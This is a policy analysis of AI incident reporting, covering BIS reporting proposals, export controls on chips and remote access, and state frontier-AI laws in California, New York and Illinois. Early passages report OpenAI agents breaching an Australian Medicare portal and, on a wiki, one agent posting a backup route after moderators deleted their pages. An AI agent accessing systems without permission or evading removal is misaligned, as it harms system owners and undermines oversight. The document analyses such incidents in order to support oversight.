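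A clearer trigger would depend on what happened instead of how serious it was, for example, whether a model entered or changed a computer system outside the company without permission. This would cover both the wiki and the Medicare portal, but also many trivial cases, such as an agent leaving an unwanted comment on a website.

Financial trade bodies raised this problem in March 2025, in response to British regulators' proposed rules on reporting operational incidents. TheCityUK (2025), which represents the UK's financial services industry, warned that ambiguous rules would lead firms to report low-level incidents and write unnecessary interim reports. FIA (2025), a trade body for the futures industry, cited a member that examines nearly fifty incidents for each one it reports. If each examination took two hours, that firm would spend about 100 hours examining incidents for each one it reported.

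The comparison is imperfect because banks have had decades to learn which failures are routine, and FIA's figure comes from one member of an association that wanted narrower rules. AI developers might have a worse ratio at first because they know less about which odd behaviour matters. But section 705 punishes only wilful failures, so fear of prosecution for an honest mistake about a borderline case would give a company little reason to report everything.

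BIS could also use the quarterly report to reduce the number of urgent ones. A company would report within days if a model got past a security control or obtained non-public data, and list lesser incidents in its next quarterly filing. Officials would still see patterns in the lesser incidents, and the company would not have to investigate all of them immediately. This would work much less well with annual filings, because a pattern could build for a year before anyone outside the company saw it.

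### Reports sent before the facts are clear

A short deadline means some reports will be wrong. Kwon told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That is a sensible reason to delay a full account. Early official statements about the incident were incomplete. In September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese mentioned the Medicare portal and three other websites that the agents may have visited, and OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five.

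But the owner of a system can often act before anyone has all the facts. Services Australia needed to know which portal was affected, how the agent got in and whom to call. Kwon likewise told the inquiry that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". Anthropic said it would notify the Australian authorities within days, or sooner, if it found such a case. Both companies said they would welcome a mandatory reporting regime.

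A rule can require two reports on a problem. The first would be a short notice stating what the company knows, what it doesn't know yet, whether the problem is continuing and who can answer questions. A fuller account would follow a few weeks later, and the company could correct the notice without penalty if it had acted honestly. Officials would have to treat the notice as provisional. They could not publish it or use it as the only basis for a lasting restriction.

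OpenAI's disclosure framework shows the risk of making deadlines depend on an investigation. Six days after emailing Services Australia, the company published this voluntary framework for disclosing cases in which its models behave in ways it did not intend. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those where it may need to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed deadline, and the Medicare breach would probably have been one of them. Public disclosure can reasonably wait for an investigation, but a private warning to the affected party needs a deadline that doesn't depend on the investigation.

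### What a company does not notice

No deadline would have made OpenAI report the Medicare portal breach in June or July, because OpenAI had not found it. The Australian government hadn't found it either. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Kwon accepted that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, and Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. The most serious limit on event-triggered reports is that a company that monitors its agents badly will discover less and therefore report less.

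Finding these incidents is also expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, with about 7,000 dedicated chips searching 50 petabytes of data. Three months at that rate would cost about $45 million, far more than anyone has suggested the quarterly reports would cost. A company trying to save money would therefore cut back on searching rather than reporting.

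Quarterly reports can partly make up for this, because officials can ask how a company looks for problems as well as what it has found. An event-triggered rule alone gives them no occasion to ask. If a developer runs thousands of agents with internet access and reports no incidents in a quarterly report, BIS could ask what share of the agents' activity anyone checks.

Outsiders sometimes notice incidents first. Researchers, not OpenAI, made the wiki episode public. The wiki's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a way for the others to find a backup (Fortune, 2026). The researchers said the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site, and they inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down. A reporting channel open to third parties, as IAPS proposed, would have given the moderators or the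 researchers somewhere to report what they had seen.

Reviews that a company commissions are a weaker check. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, but it set the terms and limited the review to roughly the week of the breach, as Fortune notes. BIS would not have to accept such terms, because section 705 lets it inspect records and take sworn testimony.

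Chaudhry proposed ways to detect unreported training runs without relying on the developer. Chip makers would report large sales, and data centres would report how many chips they held and watch for jumps in use that might indicate a large run. BIS could then compare these records with the developers' notifications. The method suits large runs because they need a lot of hardware, but it would not reveal an agent's behaviour or the result of a dangerous test.

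### Reports from staff

Three of the organisations wanted BIS to hear directly from employees because they are likely to see a dangerous test result before anyone else. Chaudhry pointed out that a company may mislead BIS on purpose, and that its report may give only one view when researchers honestly disagree about what a result means. A direct channel could also be faster, since an employee's message doesn't have to pass through managers and lawyers.

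Palisade Research proposed the most detailed scheme for a channel through which employees could report anything inaccurate or misleading in their company's filings, as well as other safety or security concerns. Each company would have to confirm in its reports that it had told staff about the channel and that its confidentiality agreements would not punish or discourage them from using it. Palisade wanted the rule to forbid retaliation too, but thought an anonymous channel would still be valuable if BIS could not offer that protection.

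Anonymity may be hard to preserve. Only a few people at a company may have seen a given test result, so the content of a message could identify its sender once BIS asked the company about it. BIS would also struggle to check an anonymous claim without asking for more details. Some tips would be mistaken or come from people with a grievance against their employer.

Palisade's other proposal partly deals with this. Every quarter, BIS would choose employees from several teams on a staff list and interview them about their models' abilities, their safety concerns and what they expected to happen next. Because BIS would choose them, speaking to officials would not mark employees as having complained. If BIS later questioned the company about a problem, managers would find it harder to tell whether the information came from an interview, an anonymous message or the company's own filing. The interviews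 would take up more of the technical experts' time, but BIS could hold only a few and focus on teams whose work had changed since the last report.

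## Reports required under export controls

While the 2024 proposal was inactive, BIS continued to require other reports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These reports cover AI chips, the companies that buy them and, since November 2026, some of the companies that rent time on them, but they contain almost nothing about training plans.

A company supplies information under an export control either to get a licence or to show that it doesn't need one. So a developer that never sends a controlled chip or program abroad has nothing to report to BIS, however large its training runs are.

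### How a licence requirement produces information

BIS gets its fullest information from licence applications, which it receives before anything ships. The exporter describes the goods, the buyer, the destination and the intended use. For AI chips, the exporter must also state the total processing performance (TPP) of each item, which is the sum of the TPP of every chip in it, according to the August 2026 text of the rules on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations.

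BIS can ask for much more in sensitive cases. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China and Macau. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and BIS also asks how the buyer secures them and keeps unauthorised people from using them remotely. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to customers for use in the United States. An exporter can hardly show that it meets this cap without giving BIS figures on its American sales.

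Some exports need no licence if the exporter meets certain conditions, which may include sending BIS a notice or regular reports. The exporter can avoid reporting by applying for a licence or by not shipping. Under the 2024 proposal, a company above the thresholds would have had no such choice.

Most of the information never reaches BIS. Exporters check their customers, generally keep the records for five years, and show them to officials who ask. This costs the government little and sets no reporting schedule, but officials will ask for the right file only if they already suspect something or happen to pick it.

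The maximum penalty for a wilful violation of the export rules is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, compared with one year and $10,000 for refusing to answer a BIS survey under the DPA.

### Closing the gap for rented chips

Until recently, these controls covered the sale of chips much better than their use. In 2009 BIS took the position that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could apparently still rent one in a neighbouring country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of such chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

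BIS responded with an interim final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the term US agencies now use for artificial intelligence, under an executive order.)

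An interim final rule binds companies at once, and the agency takes public comments afterwards. Congress exempted export controls from the usual requirement to consult the public first, so this rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after its release. Comments close on 19 January 2027.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre in any foreign country if the supplier has "knowledge" that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or in one of the 24 countries that Katten lists as under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

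Suppose a supplier sells 5,000 H100s to a Norwegian data centre that plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. At about 16,000 TPP each, the rented chips come to 16 million TPP, so the supplier needs a licence. If the Chinese company rented 500, the total would be 8 million and this control would not apply.

The Norwegian centre might also gain its Chinese customer a year after the chips arrive. BIS treats that change of use as a new transfer, even though the chips don't move, so the data centre needs a licence before giving the customer access. If the data centre obeys the rule, BIS would learn of the change earlier than under any fixed reporting schedule.

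Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the deadline is 17 February 2027, and filing an application by then is not enough. The provision applies to a "significant volume" of computing power but does not define the phrase.

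### What suppliers must find out

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a chip supplier must obtain information about a data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, and be able to produce it. Data centres have a commercial reason to provide this information, because if they can't or won't provide enough, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

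The checks extend beyond direct customers, because access also counts if a company outside the restricted countries uses the chips to train models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides that company with models. A supplier may therefore have to learn something about what its customer's customer is training. This is the closest the rule comes to the subject of the 2024 proposal, but the supplier receives the information and BIS may never see it.

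Adding up the computing power is also difficult. The rule counts access across "linked data centers", which are sites whose networks let them share work and data as one resource. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it does not make clear whether to combine the access of separate restricted customers. Two unrelated Chinese companies renting 500 H100s each would have 8 million TPP apiece, below the threshold, but 16 million together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that industry comment on both the threshold and the method for adding up capacity.

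One exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop, but not systems that generate text, images or software. A supplier using the exemption must file an online report that gives the customer's name, the aggregate total processing performance (TPP) and the checks the supplier made. Katten warns that the rule's preamble seems to contradict the exemption, because it suggests that data centres serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days.

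BIS may also receive voluntary disclosures about past rentals. It argues that an October 2023 rule restricting exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China already covered some rentals, including those where such a company was the buyer or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule to disclose this voluntarily. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about past arrangements contestable, and a company that believed renting was lawful must now decide whether to disclose. Disclosure normally reduces the penalty, but it also admits a violation that BIS might not have discovered or been able to prove.

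### The monthly report

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and lets the Secretary of Commerce add other countries. BIS exempts shipments to recipients that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". An American cloud company building a data centre in Malaysia, for example, can use this exemption.

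Law firms agree that the report is monthly, and the exporter very probably has to file it. Katten's list of key points assigns the duty to the American recipients, but its fuller explanation assigns it to the exporter. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) also names the exporter, and Morrison Foerster names the "exporter, reexporter, or transferor", which adds companies that send chips from one foreign country to another or pass them on within one. The recipient would therefore have to file only if it later passed the chips on itself, for example to another American company in Malaysia.

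The contents also point to the seller. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report identifies:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the export classification, product name and stock code
- the TPP, quantity and date.

An exporter has nearly all of this information in its sales records. The exporter doesn't have to explain what the recipient will train or how the recipient will test a model.

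Each report is due by the first business day of the month after the shipment. For any shipment in December 2026, that is 4 January 2027, after the New Year holiday and a weekend. An exporter that ships on 31 December would have four days to report, and only the last is a business day. Companies that shipped in the rule's first twelve days had to report by 1 December.

In its summary of the rule, BIS says it chose the countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that someone may send the chips on to a buyer who could not lawfully get them. The summary does not explain why the reports are monthly, but the risk of diversion suggests a possible reason. A reseller can move chips within days, so an inspector who learns of a delivery within a month is more likely to find the chips, or at least the person who signed for them, than one who learns of it at the end of the year.

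For exports of conventional arms, BIS takes the data it needs from the electronic customs filings that exporters already make, and requires no further report. That would work less well for AI chips, because a company may ship them directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia without a US export filing.

A list of shipments takes little judgement, and software can compile much of it. Once a company has set up its system, both parts of the reporting burden described earlier, the extra hours per filing and the hours for describing events, should be low. The monthly schedule is therefore not evidence that developers could easily describe their training plans and safety tests every month.

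If an exporter misses a reporting deadline, a shipment that was lawful when it left might become an unlicensed export, because the exemption depends on the report. Under the 2024 proposal, by contrast, a developer that missed a notification would have broken the reporting rule, but its training run would still have been lawful.

Anyone who wants a different reporting interval has until 19 January to ask for it. An exporter might gain more by asking for a later deadline, since the other regular reports in the same part of the EAR are due within about a month of the end of the reporting period.

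### How the calendar compares with other export reports

Part 743 of the EAR contains several of these older duties, each with its own schedule. The table compares them with the new monthly report. The entries for the older duties come from the March 2026 text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Special Reporting and Notification*. The last column gives the longest possible time between a shipment or other reportable transfer and its reporting deadline.

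| Subject of the report | Period covered | Deadline | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips for American companies in the five countries | One month | First business day of the next month | About 1 month |
| High-performance computers sent to certain countries | One month | Last day of the next month | About 2 months |
| AI chips made for certain designers | Three months | 30 days after the period | About 4 months |
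| Sensitive goods sent under some licence exceptions | Six months | 1 August or 1 February | About 7 months |
| Technology for advanced transistors, under a general licence | One year | 1 February | About 13 months |

BIS evidently has no standard reporting interval. Some of the differences depend on how the government uses the information. For example, the United Nations arms register is annual, while members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement that coordinates export controls, exchange information on arms deliveries every six months.

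The rule on transistor technology combines an annual report with an event-triggered one. If a company uses the general licence to share this technology with employees from certain countries, it must tell BIS within 30 days of one of them leaving. BIS uses the same combination for quantum technology. The agency and its exporters are therefore already familiar with the mixture of regular and event-triggered reports that some safety organisations wanted for AI developers.

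Section 743.9 requires the quarterly reports on AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the section in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025). The rule was partly meant to help chip factories comply with the controls, because a factory often makes chips to another company's design and may not know whether that company is hiding the real buyer.

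Under section 743.9, the factory reports who designed the chips, which products it made and how many it sold to the designer that quarter. It also submits a form with the results of its customer checks. The quarters start in May, August, November and February. For example, the report on chips sold from May to July is due by 30 August.

These reports could add to the monthly ones by letting BIS count chips where they are made as well as where they arrive. But the count has a large gap, because factories may leave out designers on BIS's approved list, which includes Nvidia and other big American companies, when those designers also meet the conditions for authorised status. The reports therefore cover less familiar customers more than the companies whose chips train most frontier models.

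The November rule makes it harder for some designers to qualify as authorised. Companies headquartered in Israel, for instance, can no longer qualify, according to Holland & Knight. Unless BIS has approved such a designer, the factory will need a licence to supply the designer's advanced chips, and BIS will get the information from the licence application instead of a quarterly report.

### Why 12 million TPP is so low

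For an H100 using 16-bit numbers, speed in trillions of operations per second times bit length gives about

1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP.

At 8 bits the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so a company can't change its total by choosing a different number format.

The number of chips that add up to 12 million TPP depends on how powerful each chip is. The main control covers a chip on speed alone once it reaches 4,800 TPP, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

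| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed for 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest chip controlled on speed alone | 4,800 | 2,500 |
| Nvidia H100 | About 16,000 | About 750 |
| Nvidia B200, a later model | About 36,000 | About 330 |

The 750 H100s could perform at most 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second. The 2024 proposal's cluster threshold of 10^20 is about 133 times higher.

BIS set that cluster threshold to identify companies that could train the largest models. 750 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so nobody would use them for a training run that large. If BIS had required quarterly reports from everyone with that many chips, universities and many ordinary businesses would have had to file them.

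The export rule, by contrast, is meant to keep certain companies from getting useful amounts of computing power. BIS is concerned about both training and running advanced models, and mentions weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A group of 750 H100s can run a finished model for many users, fine-tune one, or train a smaller one. In 90 days at 40% of peak speed, it could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, more than 20 times the 10^23 threshold that the 2023 executive order set for biological models. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, renting the chips for that long would cost only $3 million to $5 million.

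A low threshold also makes it harder to split a large project. A restricted company could rent slightly less than 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected data centres, and the rule, as the law firms describe it, would not add the amounts together. The company would need more than 133 such contracts to assemble 10^20 operations per second, and the connections between the sites would be slow. If the threshold were ten times higher, it would need about 14 contracts.

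The two numbers measure different things. The 2024 proposal counted all the computing power in a cluster, whoever used it, while the November rule counts only the part available to restricted companies. Under the data-centre control, a foreign site with 100,000 H100s and no restricted customers doesn't need a licence, but a site with 1,000 may need one if it rents them all to a Chinese company.

A low threshold is tolerable in the export rule because most data centres have few or no customers in the restricted group, although they still have to check. A reporting duty based on size alone would apply to every data centre above the threshold, whoever its customers are. The export threshold is therefore not good evidence that 10^20 was too high.

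### Controls on model weights

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to apply export controls to models as well as chips. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for some countries. It would also have controlled the unpublished weights of advanced models, using the same 10^26 threshold for training compute as the 2024 proposal.

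Under the weights control, a developer would have needed a licence to send model weights to a data centre in a restricted destination, but it could have trained the model and kept the weights in the United States without reporting anything to BIS.

The rule's notices about hardware were closer to advance reporting. Under an exception for smaller amounts of computing power, anyone sending 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, had to notify BIS before the shipment, according to JD Supra. The buyer also had to certify that it met the conditions and tell BIS when it reached its annual limit. Large data-centre operators could get a general authorisation for many countries, but had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between those countries or building in a new one, according to the text on CustomsMobile. This would have given officials early warning of clusters abroad, but not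 of those in the United States, where many of the largest are.

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations until BIS rescinded it in November 2026, removing both the weights control and the data-centre authorisation.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by letter, without changing a published rule. Under the November rule, a company needs a licence for chips bound for data centres if BIS informs it that they present an unacceptable risk of a restricted use. The licence letters of June 2026 instead concerned Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. Their legal basis is uncertain. A power to notify individual companies seems a more natural basis than the control on model weights, which was still in the regulations but which BIS had said 13 months earlier it would not enforce.

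A company that needs this kind of licence gives BIS information when it applies, and BIS can attach reporting conditions to a licence it grants. The licence requirement does not by itself oblige a developer to report its training runs or test results on a schedule.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have covered training runs more directly. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any transaction with them that could result in the training of a large model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity.

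The provider would have had to report within 15 days of the transaction, or of learning about it, rather than on a fixed schedule. The report would have given the customer's identity, the approximate number of operations the run would use, and its likely start and finish dates. The proposal's legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, rather than the DPA or the export-control statute. The 1977 act lets the President regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency.

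A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but often not what the customer is computing. It could still have noticed the largest runs, because they need so many chips. A customer that divided its work among several providers would have been much harder to detect.

The department does not appear to have issued a final rule. The identity checks would be easier to revive than the duty to report training runs, because they came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, while the reporting duty came from the revoked Executive Order 14110.

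The November 2026 rule leaves part of the gap open because it applies only to exports and transfers abroad, not to a chip sold to a data centre in Virginia. Wiley thinks the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. A Chinese company that rents thousands of chips in the United States therefore seems to fall outside the new data-centre control, although the same rental in Malaysia could require a licence.

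## What developers now report under state law and voluntary agreements

BIS learns from the export-control reports where chips go. To find out about the models that developers train on them, officials now depend mainly on three state laws and on what companies volunteer. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois delays some of the heaviest duties until 2028.

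The state laws cover model risks, developers' safety practices and serious incidents. The 2024 proposal would first have given officials advance notice of large training runs and a record of who holds the biggest clusters, and the state laws provide little of this information.

### Whom California's law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the regular duties apply only to large developers.

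The training threshold is the same as in the 2024 proposal, but California was clearer about how to count computing power. A developer must add the computing power used for later fine-tuning to that of the original training run. To be a frontier developer, it must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power itself to meet the threshold. A volunteer who fine-tunes someone else's huge open model is therefore very probably not a frontier developer. This addresses most of Mozilla's concern about open-source contributors.

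The revenue test exempts a well-funded start-up from most duties even if it trains a frontier model. It would still have to publish a short report on each model and report serious incidents. But the civil penalties in SB 53, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers, so the smaller company's duties would be hard to enforce.

SB 53 has no threshold for computing clusters, so a cloud provider that never trains a large model reports nothing. The law also leaves out capable models trained with less than 10^26 operations, even when a large developer releases them. GPT-5 may have been one of these models. The Legislature encouraged developers to report incidents involving smaller models but did not require it.

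California's Department of Technology must review these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year thereafter. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check this. The department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to pass. The federal government now has no similar yearly occasion to reconsider the 10^26 figure.

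### What California requires, and when

Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

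Every frontier developer must issue a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The system card that many companies already issue with a new model can serve as the report. The report does not have to include the compute used in training.

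A company can use a powerful model in-house for months before releasing it, or never release it, and no transparency report is due in that time. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default interval is three months, but a developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing, and doesn't need its approval. Anthropic, which in 2024 asked BIS for twice-yearly reports, could probably adopt that schedule in California.

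SB 53 requires large developers to summarise any assessments but sets no minimum number, so how often a developer has something to report depends on how often its own framework calls for an assessment. The developer must follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. But if the framework called for one assessment a year, the developer might have nothing to summarise in the other three quarters, and SB 53 does not require the affirmation of no activity that BIS proposed.

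A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 15-day report can be brief. It gives the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report later.

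SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if someone dies or is injured. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A spy could therefore copy a frontier model's weights without the company having to report it under SB 53. The Medicare portal breach would probably not have qualified as an incident either, unless OpenAI's agent had also deceived the company in this way.

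SB 53 also sets a schedule for reporting within the company. Large developers must give the employees who manage these risks a way to raise concerns anonymously. They must send monthly updates to an employee who raises a concern and share the disclosures with officers and directors at least quarterly. The employees can also go to the state attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. Contractors such as outside red-teamers lack this protection because legislators removed them from the bill, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September.

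### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires almost the same framework and transparency reports from almost the same companies. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state and exempts academic research at New York universities.

In New York, reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires large developers to send the office a summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months. They can ask for another reasonable schedule, but unlike in California, the office must agree to it. This difference may settle the interval for both states, because a company that has to write a quarterly summary for New York saves almost no work by sending the same document to California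 only twice a year.

California and New York define a critical safety incident the same way, but New York requires developers to report one within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists this among the main differences between the laws. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so, which means it can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. Companies will probably report to California within 72 hours too, since they have little reason to withhold from one state what they have just told another.

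New York also requires registration. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names and offices, three contacts and its main owners, which for a private company means anyone with a stake of 5% or more. The contacts could save hours in an emergency. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information materially changes. The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", so the office might be able to add a question about training compute, though a developer could argue that the office can require only what the Act lists.

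Large developers pay for the office through a levy. This addresses a weakness of the 2024 proposal, which would have required BIS to pay for analysts from its own budget. The Department of Financial Services also has broad authority to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so New York's requirements may become more detailed without a new statute.

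### Illinois's annual audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that legislators modelled much of it on the California and New York laws. It has the same $500 million revenue threshold, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general oversee it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*. Large developers must also submit periodic summaries of internal-use risk, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill.

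Illinois's law adds an annual audit by an independent third party, which large developers must commission from 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty to have a safety framework starts the same day, while the whistleblower rules and a required disclosure to the state start a year earlier, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

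Under the California and New York laws, the developer writes the framework, arranges the assessments and summarises the results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. An auditor could check, for example, whether a company completed every assessment its framework required and whether its summaries matched the results. An annual audit may not find an omission for up to a year, so it can't replace prompt reports, but it gives developers a reason to make those reports accurate.

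The table sets out the main state duties.

| Report | Trigger or frequency | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York) | Annual review, with material changes published within 30 days | The public | Developer may redact |
| Transparency report (California, New York) | Release of a new or substantially changed model | The public | Developer may redact |
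| Internal-use summary (California) | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records law |
| Internal-use summary (New York) | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the state accepts | Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public-records law |
| Critical safety incident (California) | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records law |
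| Critical safety incident (New York) | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public-records law |
| Disclosure statement (New York) | Every two years, or on a change of ownership or material facts | Department of Financial Services | Outside the exemption for incident and risk reports |
| Independent audit (Illinois) | Annual, from 2028 | Independent auditor | The Act regulates publication of the results |

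California and New York also share the 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life.

### What companies asked for and what they got

California's quarterly summaries were a concession to companies. Earlier versions of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their assessments of models they used internally. In response to opposition, legislators removed these assessments from the public documents and required confidential summaries instead.

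The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and the technology association TechNet still objected to the three-month interval. In a joint letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they called it "unnecessary" and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the summaries. CCIA had made similar arguments against BIS's quarterly schedule and suggested reporting twice a year instead. But in objecting to the interval, the groups ignored the bill's option of another reasonable schedule, which stayed in the final law. For a company that wants to report less often, a schedule it can set itself is better than a twice-yearly one.

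The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, criticized the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents as unreasonable. It argued that companies must investigate before they know whether an event qualifies, and that the bill left unclear whether the period began with suspicion, reasonable belief or confirmation. The joint letter accepted that 15 days might be reasonable but requested flexibility when facts emerge slowly, and a 60-day period to correct violations.

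California kept the 15-day deadline and gave companies no such correction period, but they can file an amended report, which addresses much of the concern about missing facts. The final text still doesn't define discovery. New York later settled that question by making reasonable belief enough to start a 72-hour deadline, which the software companies probably didn't want.

Companies got much more of what they wanted on which incidents they have to report. In the August 2025 version that the Business Software Alliance criticised, any unauthorised access to model weights was a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. A model reaching one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time also counted, a trigger close to what some safety organisations had wanted from BIS. The alliance feared that companies would report too much, for example when an employee gains access to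 weights through a clerical error and changes nothing. Legislators then removed the capability trigger and limited the weights trigger to cases involving death or injury. They could have excluded harmless mistakes by staff and still required companies to report theft.

Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The trade bodies behind the joint letter opposed any revenue test, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that smaller developers can build risky models. The expert group that Newsom had appointed to study frontier AI also doubted thresholds based on company size. The trade bodies' argument favours covering more companies, which seems at odds with the industry's complaints to BIS about the burden on start-ups.

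The July 2025 version of SB 53 required annual audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection chose that date to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The Business Software Alliance replied that even 2030 might be too early, because auditors had no agreed standards and would need access to trade secrets. California dropped the audit requirement, and Illinois then adopted one that starts in 2028. The lack of standards may become less of a problem because California has enacted laws creating a process to validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

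Anthropic supported SB 53. It told legislators that without legal requirements, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic already published a safety policy and detailed system cards, so complying with the law would probably cost it less than it would cost a rival that did not publish them.

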